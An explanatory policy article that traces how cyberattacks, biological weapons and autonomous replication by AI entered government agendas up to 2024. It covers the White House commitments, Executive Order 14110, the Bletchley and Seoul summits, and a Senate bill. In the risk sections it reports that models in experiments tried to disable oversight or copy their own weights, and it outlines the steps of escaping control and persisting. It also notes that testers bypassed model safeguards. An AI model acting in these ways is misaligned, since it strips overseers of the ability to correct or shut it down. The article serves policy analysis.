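# Extreme AI risks on the policy agenda: cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous replication

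## What are the three risks, and why do governments group them?

Extreme AI risks are risks of mass casualties, or of damage on a comparable scale, from the most capable artificial intelligence models. Since 2023 governments have singled out three. A model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or it could copy itself onto new computers and keep running without human help. Researchers call the third risk autonomous replication. The leading AI companies test their models for all three.

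Two papers set out the reasoning early. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide how to train, release and guard them. Its authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments' plans fell far short of what rapid progress required and barely addressed AI systems that act on their own. It called for rules that tighten automatically once models reach set levels of ability.

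Definitions of "extreme" harm vary. Shevlane and colleagues suggested defining it as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a disruption of the political order such as a war between states. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, and laws use other thresholds.

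### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. That standard rises, so a frontier model from 2024 is ordinary in 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by a largely Chinese writing group, also counts agents built on these models as frontier AI. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

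Developers train a model on large amounts of data by adjusting the strength of the connections in a network of simple calculating units. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Many companies keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for abuse and cut a user off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards and run it where no one is monitoring. Stolen weights would create much the same problem.

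Rules for frontier models need to specify which models they cover. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, and a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Computation is easier to check, because a developer knows how much it has used, whereas finding out what a model can do requires testing. But computation is only a rough indicator of danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra computation while a model is answering, which a compute threshold may miss. Capability thresholds appear mainly in safety frameworks, which are published policies stating what a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level. A pre-deployment test checks for these capabilities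 before a model is released.

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI model as a tool. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting outside its developer's or user's direction. Some authors use this term only for cases where people have no clear way to regain control. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biological weapons get most of the attention in this group, partly because some pathogens spread from person to person, so a small release can do harm far from where it began.

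Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with AI than with other means they have, such as web search. The comparison matters because a model can recite a textbook correctly without giving any uplift to someone who owns the book.

### Biological weapons

A person or group that intends to carry out a biological attack must know what to make and how to make it, obtain the materials and equipment, succeed in the laboratory work, and then release the agent. The attack fails if any one of these steps fails.

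AI helps most directly with knowledge. A general-purpose model can gather scattered information, explain it to a beginner and answer follow-up questions. It can also help work out why a laboratory procedure failed, a practical skill that people used to learn only at the bench. Specialised biological design tools, trained on biological data, may help with design. A model can advise on getting materials and equipment, but suppliers still decide whom to serve, and the intent comes from the person.

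Experts can accept the same facts and still disagree about the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting the knowledge right, one in ten of obtaining the materials, and one in ten of succeeding in the laboratory. The chance of doing all three is one in a thousand. If a model raises the first chance to nine in ten, the total rises ninefold but is still less than one per cent. If it also raises the chance of laboratory success to nine in ten, the total passes eight per cent. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether AI help stops at knowledge, and on how hard the remaining steps are. It also depends on who gets the help, because giving novices a chance adds to the number of possible attackers, while speeding up experts could make attacks worse.

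Past attacks suggest that the later steps are hard. Chin draws a parallel with the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had expert knowledge and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. The sender had already completed the steps where AI might help, yet the toll was far below the thresholds above. Shevlane and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

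### Cyberattacks

In a typical cyberattack, the attacker first searches for a flaw in the target's software, then writes code that exploits it to get inside. From the first machine, the attacker moves to others on the same network while avoiding detection, and finally steals data, locks files for ransom, or disables whatever the computers control.

Every step of a cyberattack happens on computers, without a laboratory or a supplier, so AI could affect every step. Chin notes that in theory AI systems could run an entire attack without a person involved. The first two steps are closest to ordinary programming. Moving through a network takes something more like judgement, because the attacker has to decide what to do next in an unfamiliar system while defenders respond. Shevlane and colleagues also listed a less noticeable route, in which a model that helps people write software inserts subtle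 bugs for someone to exploit later.

The harm from a cyberattack depends on the target, and most intrusions cause financial losses rather than deaths. Cyberattacks are so the least obvious member of the group, and Chin remarks that people do not typically regard them as catastrophic. The usual example of physical damage is Stuxnet, a self-spreading program discovered in 2010 that reportedly destroyed or disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Cyberattacks also differ from biological weapons in that the same ability can help the defender, since a model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner, who may fix them first.

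### Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains computing power, installs working copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. Self-copying refers only to the second step, starting a working copy on another machine.

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment and colleagues gave an early definition of autonomous replication, which they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". It included using money or other resources to get more computing power, and installing the system's own weights and supporting software on new machines. They deliberately did not require the system to break out of its developer's control, because if the weights leak or are stolen, the system or whoever is running it already has them. The same is true of an open-weight model.

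The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, restored escape to the definition of replication. Its 2025 set of tests, *RepliBench*, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, getting a copy to run on new machines, and persistence, which means keeping hold of those machines and staying out of human control for a long period.

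Each step has its own obstacles. Computing power costs money, which a system would have to earn, perhaps through online piecework, or steal. Companies that rent out computers may also ask for proof of identity. A copy needs the model's weights, the program that runs them and a machine large enough to hold them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) acknowledges that hardware is a constraint for the most capable models, which may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware than small ones. Persistence may be the hardest step to judge from a laboratory, because it depends on how thoroughly the machines' owners look for the copies and how quickly they act together.

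### Why governments treat the three together

All three risks could cause great harm quickly. Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, which works when the accidents are small and frequent. But an epidemic, or AI copies that nobody can fully remove, would give them little opportunity to learn from a first case. The World Internet Conference makes a similar distinction in its recommendations. It prioritizes prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and tests before deployment and preset capability thresholds for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues went further and argued that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may choose ineffective or harmful measures,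 and those who wait may leave people exposed.

Another reason for grouping these risks is that evaluators can test a model for the abilities behind them before its release. By the time Shevlane and colleagues wrote, outside evaluators had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for signs of self-replication, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4's skills in hacking and in buying certain chemicals. Shevlane and colleagues left out risks that arise mainly from how AI interacts with the economy and society, because examining a model reveals less about them.

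Bengio and colleagues concluded that tests can show that a model has dangerous abilities but cannot reliably rule them out, and that decisions that rely on a model lacking an ability need large safety margins. A model that fails to break into a computer during a test may have been prompted badly. Researchers discovered many months after GPT-3 appeared that it did much better on some problems when they prompted it to reason in steps, an ability it had had all along. UK AISI is more hopeful about replication, inferring that a model that cannot perform the component tasks probably cannot replicate. That inference is reasonable if the list of tasks is complete and the model performed at its full ability in the tests.

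Another reason to group the risks is that one model may have all of these abilities. The same training gives a frontier model skill in both biology and hacking, along with the planning and programming skills that autonomous replication would require, and a single decision to release the model makes them all available. The abilities can also strengthen one another, since a model that hacks well could steal computing power to run copies of itself. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous abilities at once.

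There is no standard list of exactly three extreme AI risks. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, persuasion and political strategy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

### Where the grouping strains

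Governments list biological weapons and cyberattacks chiefly because people who want to cause harm could misuse AI to do so. They list autonomous replication chiefly because developers could lose control of a system, which may happen without anyone intending harm. To limit misuse, a company can check who its customers are, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but those measures do little about a system that acts against its developer's wishes from inside the developer's own computers.

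The evidence for these risks also differs in kind. The World Internet Conference separates misuse from loss of control and self-replication. It finds that misuse has already caused considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger the other two remain poorly understood.

Still, each of the three dangers can arise from either misuse or loss of control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes two separate replication threats. In one, people deliberately release AI "worms", programs that adapt as they spread from machine to machine. In the other, an AI agent replicates on its own initiative. Bengio and colleagues feared that AI systems pursuing their own goals might hack, and in an open conflict might even use biological weapons.

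Replication also differs from the other two risks because its end point, a copy running on a computer, is not itself a harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) names some direct effects, such as copies using up computing resources and disrupting other services, but these are far from mass casualties. UK AISI says the consequences could range from a minor annoyance, like a particularly malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. Replication is serious because it takes away the simplest remedy for everything else an AI system might do, which is to switch it off.

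### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues proposed one set of tests for whether a model could cause extreme harm (its capability) and another for whether it would tend to (its propensity). They also suggested a cautious rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own tendencies are bad.

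In cases of misuse, the user supplies the harmful intent, and the tendency that matters in the model is whether it refuses. Refusals give limited protection in an open-weight model because users can train them away, so assessing the risk mostly means assessing the model's abilities. For loss of control, the model's abilities and tendencies both matter, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a third factor, the setting in which people deploy the model. For example, a model that is able and inclined to copy itself can do little without access to its weights or to outside computers.

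A model can acquire a bad tendency without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned something that matched the task only in training. Bengio and colleagues worried about the same failure in far more capable systems, and about reward signals that capture only part of what the developer wants.

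Tendencies are also harder to test than abilities. A single success can prove an ability, but showing that a model will behave well means covering situations the testers have not thought of. A model's answer that it does not mind being shut down is little evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. A model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

Researchers interpret the same models' behaviour differently. In some experiments, models tried to disable oversight or copy their own weights elsewhere, which UK AISI took as a sign that the main barrier to replication may be ability rather than motivation. A year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledged that current systems may not yet have a persistent motivation to replicate, even though agents had attempted it in controlled tests.

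## How did these risks reach governments by the end of 2024?

In early 2023, these risks mainly concerned researchers and the companies that trained the models. By the end of 2024, they appeared in an American executive order, European law and statements by dozens of governments. People who built AI did much to bring the risks to governments' attention. In May 2023, the heads of leading AI companies and many academics signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no explanation of how AI might cause such a disaster, and officials who wanted to act needed something more specific.

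### Washington, July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised that their own staff and outside specialists would test major new models for dangerous behaviour, giving "significant attention" to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; models' use of tools and control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal harms such as bias. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to publish the results of their safety tests, except where publication would be dangerous.

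These promises covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market, and each company could decide how much attention counted as significant.

Four days later Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the researchers tested whether current models could supply it. The models supplied some, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without added safeguards, models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years and many more people would be technically able to carry out a large attack.

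The study and the forecast are different kinds of evidence. Amodei described the study only in broad terms and offered senators a private briefing on the rest. Withholding the details is understandable, because they could help an attacker, but it left the public unable to check the result. The forecast extended a trend in the general ability of AI models and covered only the knowledge an attack requires.

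Amodei only "suspected" that similar misuse might be possible in hacking, chemistry and nuclear technology. He placed loss of control among the long-term risks, which he thought too abstract for policymakers to approach directly, but he suggested that tests could begin to measure whether autonomous systems can escape control. Senators from both parties were also worried mainly about biological attacks, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*.

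Two academics at the same hearing argued for measures to keep AI systems under control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted regulators to remove a system from the market at once if it replicated itself or broke into other computers. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) also proposed that developers build in a way to shut down a system and all its copies, and be required to use it if the system began to replicate. Russell complained that the White House commitments listed unacceptable behaviour but promised only to pay attention to it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked for licences for developers and for research into defences against AI systems that escape control.

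The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, agreed with Russell about the commitments. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he called them "unspecific and unenforceable" and said he wanted to use the hearing to write enforceable laws. Congress had passed no such laws on these three dangers by the end of 2024.

### Executive Order 14110

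President Joe Biden acted without Congress. On 30 October 2023 he signed a long order on AI, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such threats:

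- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. Until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria, the order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that no publicly known model had then reached. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Specialised biological models are usually much smaller than general-purpose ones, so the general threshold would have missed them. ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024, took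 about 10^24 operations to train, according to its developer.

Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at their theoretical maximum.

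A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, it had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on "self-replication or propagation". The legal basis for this duty was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry for national defence. But the order gave officials no power to stop a release, even if a company reported an alarming result.

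The order covered biology in the most detail. It required the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI could help people make CBRN weapons, the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, and the White House science office to write a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that DNA synthesis was an unexpected topic for an order about AI and took its inclusion as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern. The measures on hacking were partly defensive, with pilot projects in which agencies would use AI to find and fix flaws in government software. The order addressed replication only in one line of the reporting duty.

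### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government was preparing the first international summit on AI safety. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit would focus on two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control, and gave biological attacks and cyberattacks as examples of misuse.

A week before the summit, the UK government published a longer review of the evidence, the *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. It was most confident about hacking. It judged that frontier AI was likely to make existing cyber risks significantly worse, although the models of 2023 gave attackers only limited help because they often made things up. On biology, it reported that experts disagreed and that studies had not yet compared AI with existing tools such as web search. It also reported that no AI system could replicate autonomously, though agents could perform some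 of the relevant tasks. The evidence was thus strongest for cyberattacks, while the senators in Washington had been most alarmed by biology. A government may reasonably worry more about a less certain danger if it could kill more people.

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at Bletchley Park. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. They did not mention autonomous replication, but referred more broadly to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

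That vaguer language probably made agreement easier. A country could sign without taking a view on whether a model would ever copy itself, which many experts doubted. The signatories also promised little. The declaration, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called a landmark, committed them to shared research, policies that might differ by country, and another meeting in 2024.

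### Seoul, May 2024

The Bletchley summit led to an international review of the science, chaired by Bengio. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out on 17 May 2024, a few days before the second summit, in Seoul. Experts nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations advised on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a successor to that report.

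The interim report made cautious claims about all three dangers. The few available studies did not clearly show that AI made dangerous pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. AI could make some kinds of hacking easier, but there was no substantial evidence that it could automate sophisticated attacks. The report described broad agreement that existing general-purpose systems could not cause a loss of control, but deep disagreement about whether future systems might.

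At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but China did not. The signatories agreed to work towards shared thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. They gave two examples of abilities that could create severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, including by autonomous replication. The examples did not include cyberattacks, which had been in the Bletchley Declaration.

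Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. The signatories came from several regions and included Zhipu AI of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, stating which risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level. Each company still chose its own thresholds, but these promises went further than the White House commitments, under which companies had promised to test models but not to act on the results.

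### How the wording on replication travelled

Autonomous replication was the one danger for which the British paper had found no working example in 2023, but many official texts still mentioned it. Much of this repetition comes from governments reusing a phrase.

The White House commitments of July 2023 referred to the capacity of models "to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". In October, on the same day as Biden's order, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued a voluntary code for AI developers (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). The text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, uses nearly the same phrase but adds the training of other models: "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training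 other models". Its promise was no firmer than the White House one, as organisations "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate".

The G7 text referred to models copying themselves "or" training other models, without explaining either. The addition of training other models changed the meaning, because a copy has the same abilities as the original, while a model trained by another model may be more or less capable than the one that trained it. Companies also already use AI in training new models.

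The European Union then adopted the G7's wording, including the addition, in recital 110 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose but imposes no duties itself. This one lists examples of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and describes them as concerns that "international approaches" had already identified. The lawmakers therefore relied on earlier lists and added no new evidence about replication.

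Biden's order had used the phrase "self-replication or propagation", where propagation suggests spreading from machine to machine, as a computer worm does. The Seoul Ministerial Statement was more exact, referring to "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The first four words are the researchers' term, which Kinniment and colleagues had defined in 2023. The condition about approval matters because companies start new copies of their models every day to serve more customers. Under the order's wording, a model that started a second copy because an engineer asked it to would count as self-replicating. The Seoul wording excludes that case and treats unauthorised copying as one way for a system to evade oversight.

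The G7 had only asked companies to pay attention to the possibility of self-replication, in a list that also included societal risks, but people at the time read a good deal more into the phrase. *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, an article in the Australian technology magazine Information Age, took the code's warnings as a tacit endorsement of the view that AI might threaten humanity as nuclear war does.

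The table shows how the main documents treated each danger.

| Document | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Replication or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Self-replication |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Self-replication, training other models |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes, in most detail | Yes | Evading control; self-replication in the reporting duty |
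| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biotechnology | Cybersecurity | "Issues of control" only |
| Interim scientific report, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | Not among its examples of severe risk | Autonomous replication as a way to evade oversight |
| EU AI Act, recital 110, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Self-replication, training other models |
| US security memorandum, October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Malicious behaviour without human direction, building other dangerous models |

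### The two institutes and their first tests

Money and staff are another measure of attention. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, around the time of the Bletchley summit that November. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI and then CAISSI, in the same week as the summit and placed it inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 budget year. The British sum was a starting fund for several years, while the American one covered a single year, but the American institute still began with much less.

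UK AISI published its first results in May 2024, from tests of five unnamed models. Several could answer questions in chemistry and biology at an expert level, though the questions tested knowledge and didn't measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Several also solved simple hacking exercises meant for secondary school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two could complete short tasks as agents, and none managed longer tasks that required planning. Prompts could still easily bypass the safeguards on all five.

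The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then tested models together and published reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Both sets of tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The testers also tried to bypass Claude's safeguards with publicly known methods and usually succeeded. They found that o1 did better than earlier models on a set of public hacking exercises, largely because it solved cryptography problems that the others had failed to solve.

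Neither exercise included a separate test of replication, even though governments had listed it as a concern since 2023. The software development tests measured some of the skills that replication would require, but not whether a model could obtain computing power or keep a copy running. The testers warned that their time and resources had been limited and that their findings were preliminary. Both companies had taken part voluntarily.

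On 24 October 2024, shortly before the first joint report, Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, which Executive Order 14110 had called for. The memorandum made the American institute the government's main contact with AI companies for testing and told it to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, with the developers' voluntary cooperation. The tests would assess whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously without human direction, or automate the building of other models with such capabilities. The memorandum also gave the National Security Agency and the Energy Department related tasks, including classified tests of cyber and nuclear risks.

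Planning for an actual emergency had made less progress. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the National Preparedness Report, the American government's regular review of its readiness for disasters, did not cover AI risks. They proposed written response plans, regular drills, and hotlines staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency. Testing a model before release may show that it is dangerous, but officials would still need a plan for what to do if someone stole the weights or a model was already spreading.

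### What was binding in December 2024

Very little of this bound AI companies at the end of 2024. No law had been written to enforce the White House commitments, the G7 code or the Seoul commitments, though companies that ignored them risked embarrassment. The Bletchley and Seoul statements expressed governments' intentions. The security memorandum bound federal agencies, but the testing it ordered depended on the companies' consent.

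The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models would not begin until August 2025. The main legal requirement aimed at these dangers was therefore the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department began using it in January 2024 and in September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports from developers, but had not completed the rule by the end of the year.

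The duty ended when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds similar tasks in Executive Order 14409, from 2026, which expands voluntary oversight of advanced models without requiring a licence. Biden's order rested on presidential authority, so a new president could cancel it without the new act of Congress needed to repeal a federal law. During 2024, some senators and California legislators tried to put rules for these dangers into law.

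## What did American lawmakers propose in 2024?

On 16 April 2024 four senators published a short outline of a plan for federal oversight of the most capable AI models. They were the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed, and Angus King, an independent who voted mostly with the Democrats. They sent the outline to the senators leading the chamber's work on AI and invited comments until 17 May. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text but wrongly labels it as enacted on 16 April, although it was never a law or a bill.

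Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, had already proposed licences for advanced AI models in 2023. The new framework dealt only with extreme risks. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement from Senator Jack Reed's office, called it the first in Congress to do so.

### The Senate framework

The framework addressed biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Executive Order 14110, if they were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators expected regular reviews of the compute threshold. They described the models the framework would cover as "still yet to be developed".

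Oversight would begin with the companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing power for AI. They would have to report big purchases or heavy use and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. Developers would have to notify the overseeing body before they started training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four threats, and protect the model from leaks and theft. If a developer failed to give notice of a large training run, officials might still learn of it from the supplier's reports.

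The developer would need a licence before releasing the model. The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four threats. Licences would be tiered, so a low-risk model could be released with open weights, while a riskier one could be released only to vetted customers or for limited public use. The executive order had not given officials the power to require such licences.

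The senators left open who would run the system and offered four options:

- a coordinating body of several agencies, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks
- the Commerce Department, which already contained the federal standards agency and the bureau in charge of export controls
- the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information
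- a new agency

### The missing danger

The four threats did not include autonomous replication. The executive order required developers to report any tests they had run for self-replication, but the framework had no equivalent requirement. In principle, a model that could copy itself onto rented computers could have received a licence, as long as it had good safeguards against helping with weapons and cyberattacks.

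The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, objected to this gap. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) welcomed the plan but asked the senators to add compulsory tests for "model autonomy", meaning the risk that a model launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies its weights out of the developer's control, or manipulates the people operating it. As an everyday example of unintended behaviour, MIRI cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in 2023.

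The objection also affected the timing of the tests. Requiring a licence before release makes sense against misuse, because outsiders have no access to the model until then. But a model that acts on its own could do harm during training or while the developer's staff are using it. MIRI therefore wanted tests from the training stage onward, outside audits, and security standards designed to prevent both theft of a model and its escape. It conceded that ordinary protection against theft would help with both at first, and that the models of 2024 were unlikely to be able to copy their own weights out of the developer's systems.

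The senators had reasonable grounds for keeping the scope narrow. They wanted to protect national security without slowing American companies, and a closed list of threats limits what a regulator can demand. The government already employed specialists in biological, chemical, nuclear and computer security whom it could lend to the new body, but it had no comparable staff for autonomous replication. A licensing decision also needs a test that both sides trust, and MIRI itself wrote that measuring a model's full range of abilities would probably require significant new research.

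These are good reasons for not making a licence depend on a replication test in 2024, but weaker reasons for leaving replication out altogether. The senators could have required developers to run such tests and report the results without letting officials refuse a licence over them.

IBM opposed licensing of any kind. Its head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, told reporters that the law should hold developers and users liable for harm through the courts, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Padilla also argued that many outside developers examining an open model may be better at finding its dangers than one company examining its own. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage caused by an epidemic.

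### The Senate roadmap

On 15 May the four senators who had received the framework published their own plan. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had led the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The group, which had heard from more than 150 experts in nine forums, asked Senate committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, with substitute measures where tests could not yet establish this directly. It also asked the committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release.

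The roadmap acknowledged that AI could increase the risk from biological weapons and referred the committees to the recommendations of two expert commissions. It also asked them to define artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work, estimate how likely it was and how great the risks would be, and then develop a policy. It proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI innovation.

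Roll Call found that the roadmap and its supporting material mentioned existential risks just once. The roadmap was less dismissive than that makes it sound, because it also discussed weapons and general intelligence, but it proposed no rule that a committee could simply adopt. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, warned that leaving the work to committees could delay legislation until it was too late. In June, Romney told Roll Call that his own proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses".

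### From framework to bill

The framework became a bill on 19 December 2024, with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added radiological weapons to the list of threats. It also chose one of the four options, placing a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department with a budget of $50 million.

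The bill dropped the framework's licence requirement. Instead, the office would design an evaluation for developers to run themselves, and they would send in the results. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* called this a "take-home test". The office could then spend up to 90 days reviewing the model and prohibit its release if the remaining risk to national security was too high. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval", so officials would need a reason to refuse. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day.

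The bill would have required the office to compare each model with a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to a frontier model. This would have put the idea of uplift into federal law.

The bill left less room than the framework for regulating autonomous replication. It barred the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office could only study other dangers and report on them to Congress every two years. *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a statement by MacKenzie for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, described it as a safeguard against both misuse and "misalignment", which means AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend. However, the bill offered little protection against misalignment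 beyond those studies.

The bill expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, two weeks after its introduction. Romney left the Senate the same day.

### California's SB 1047

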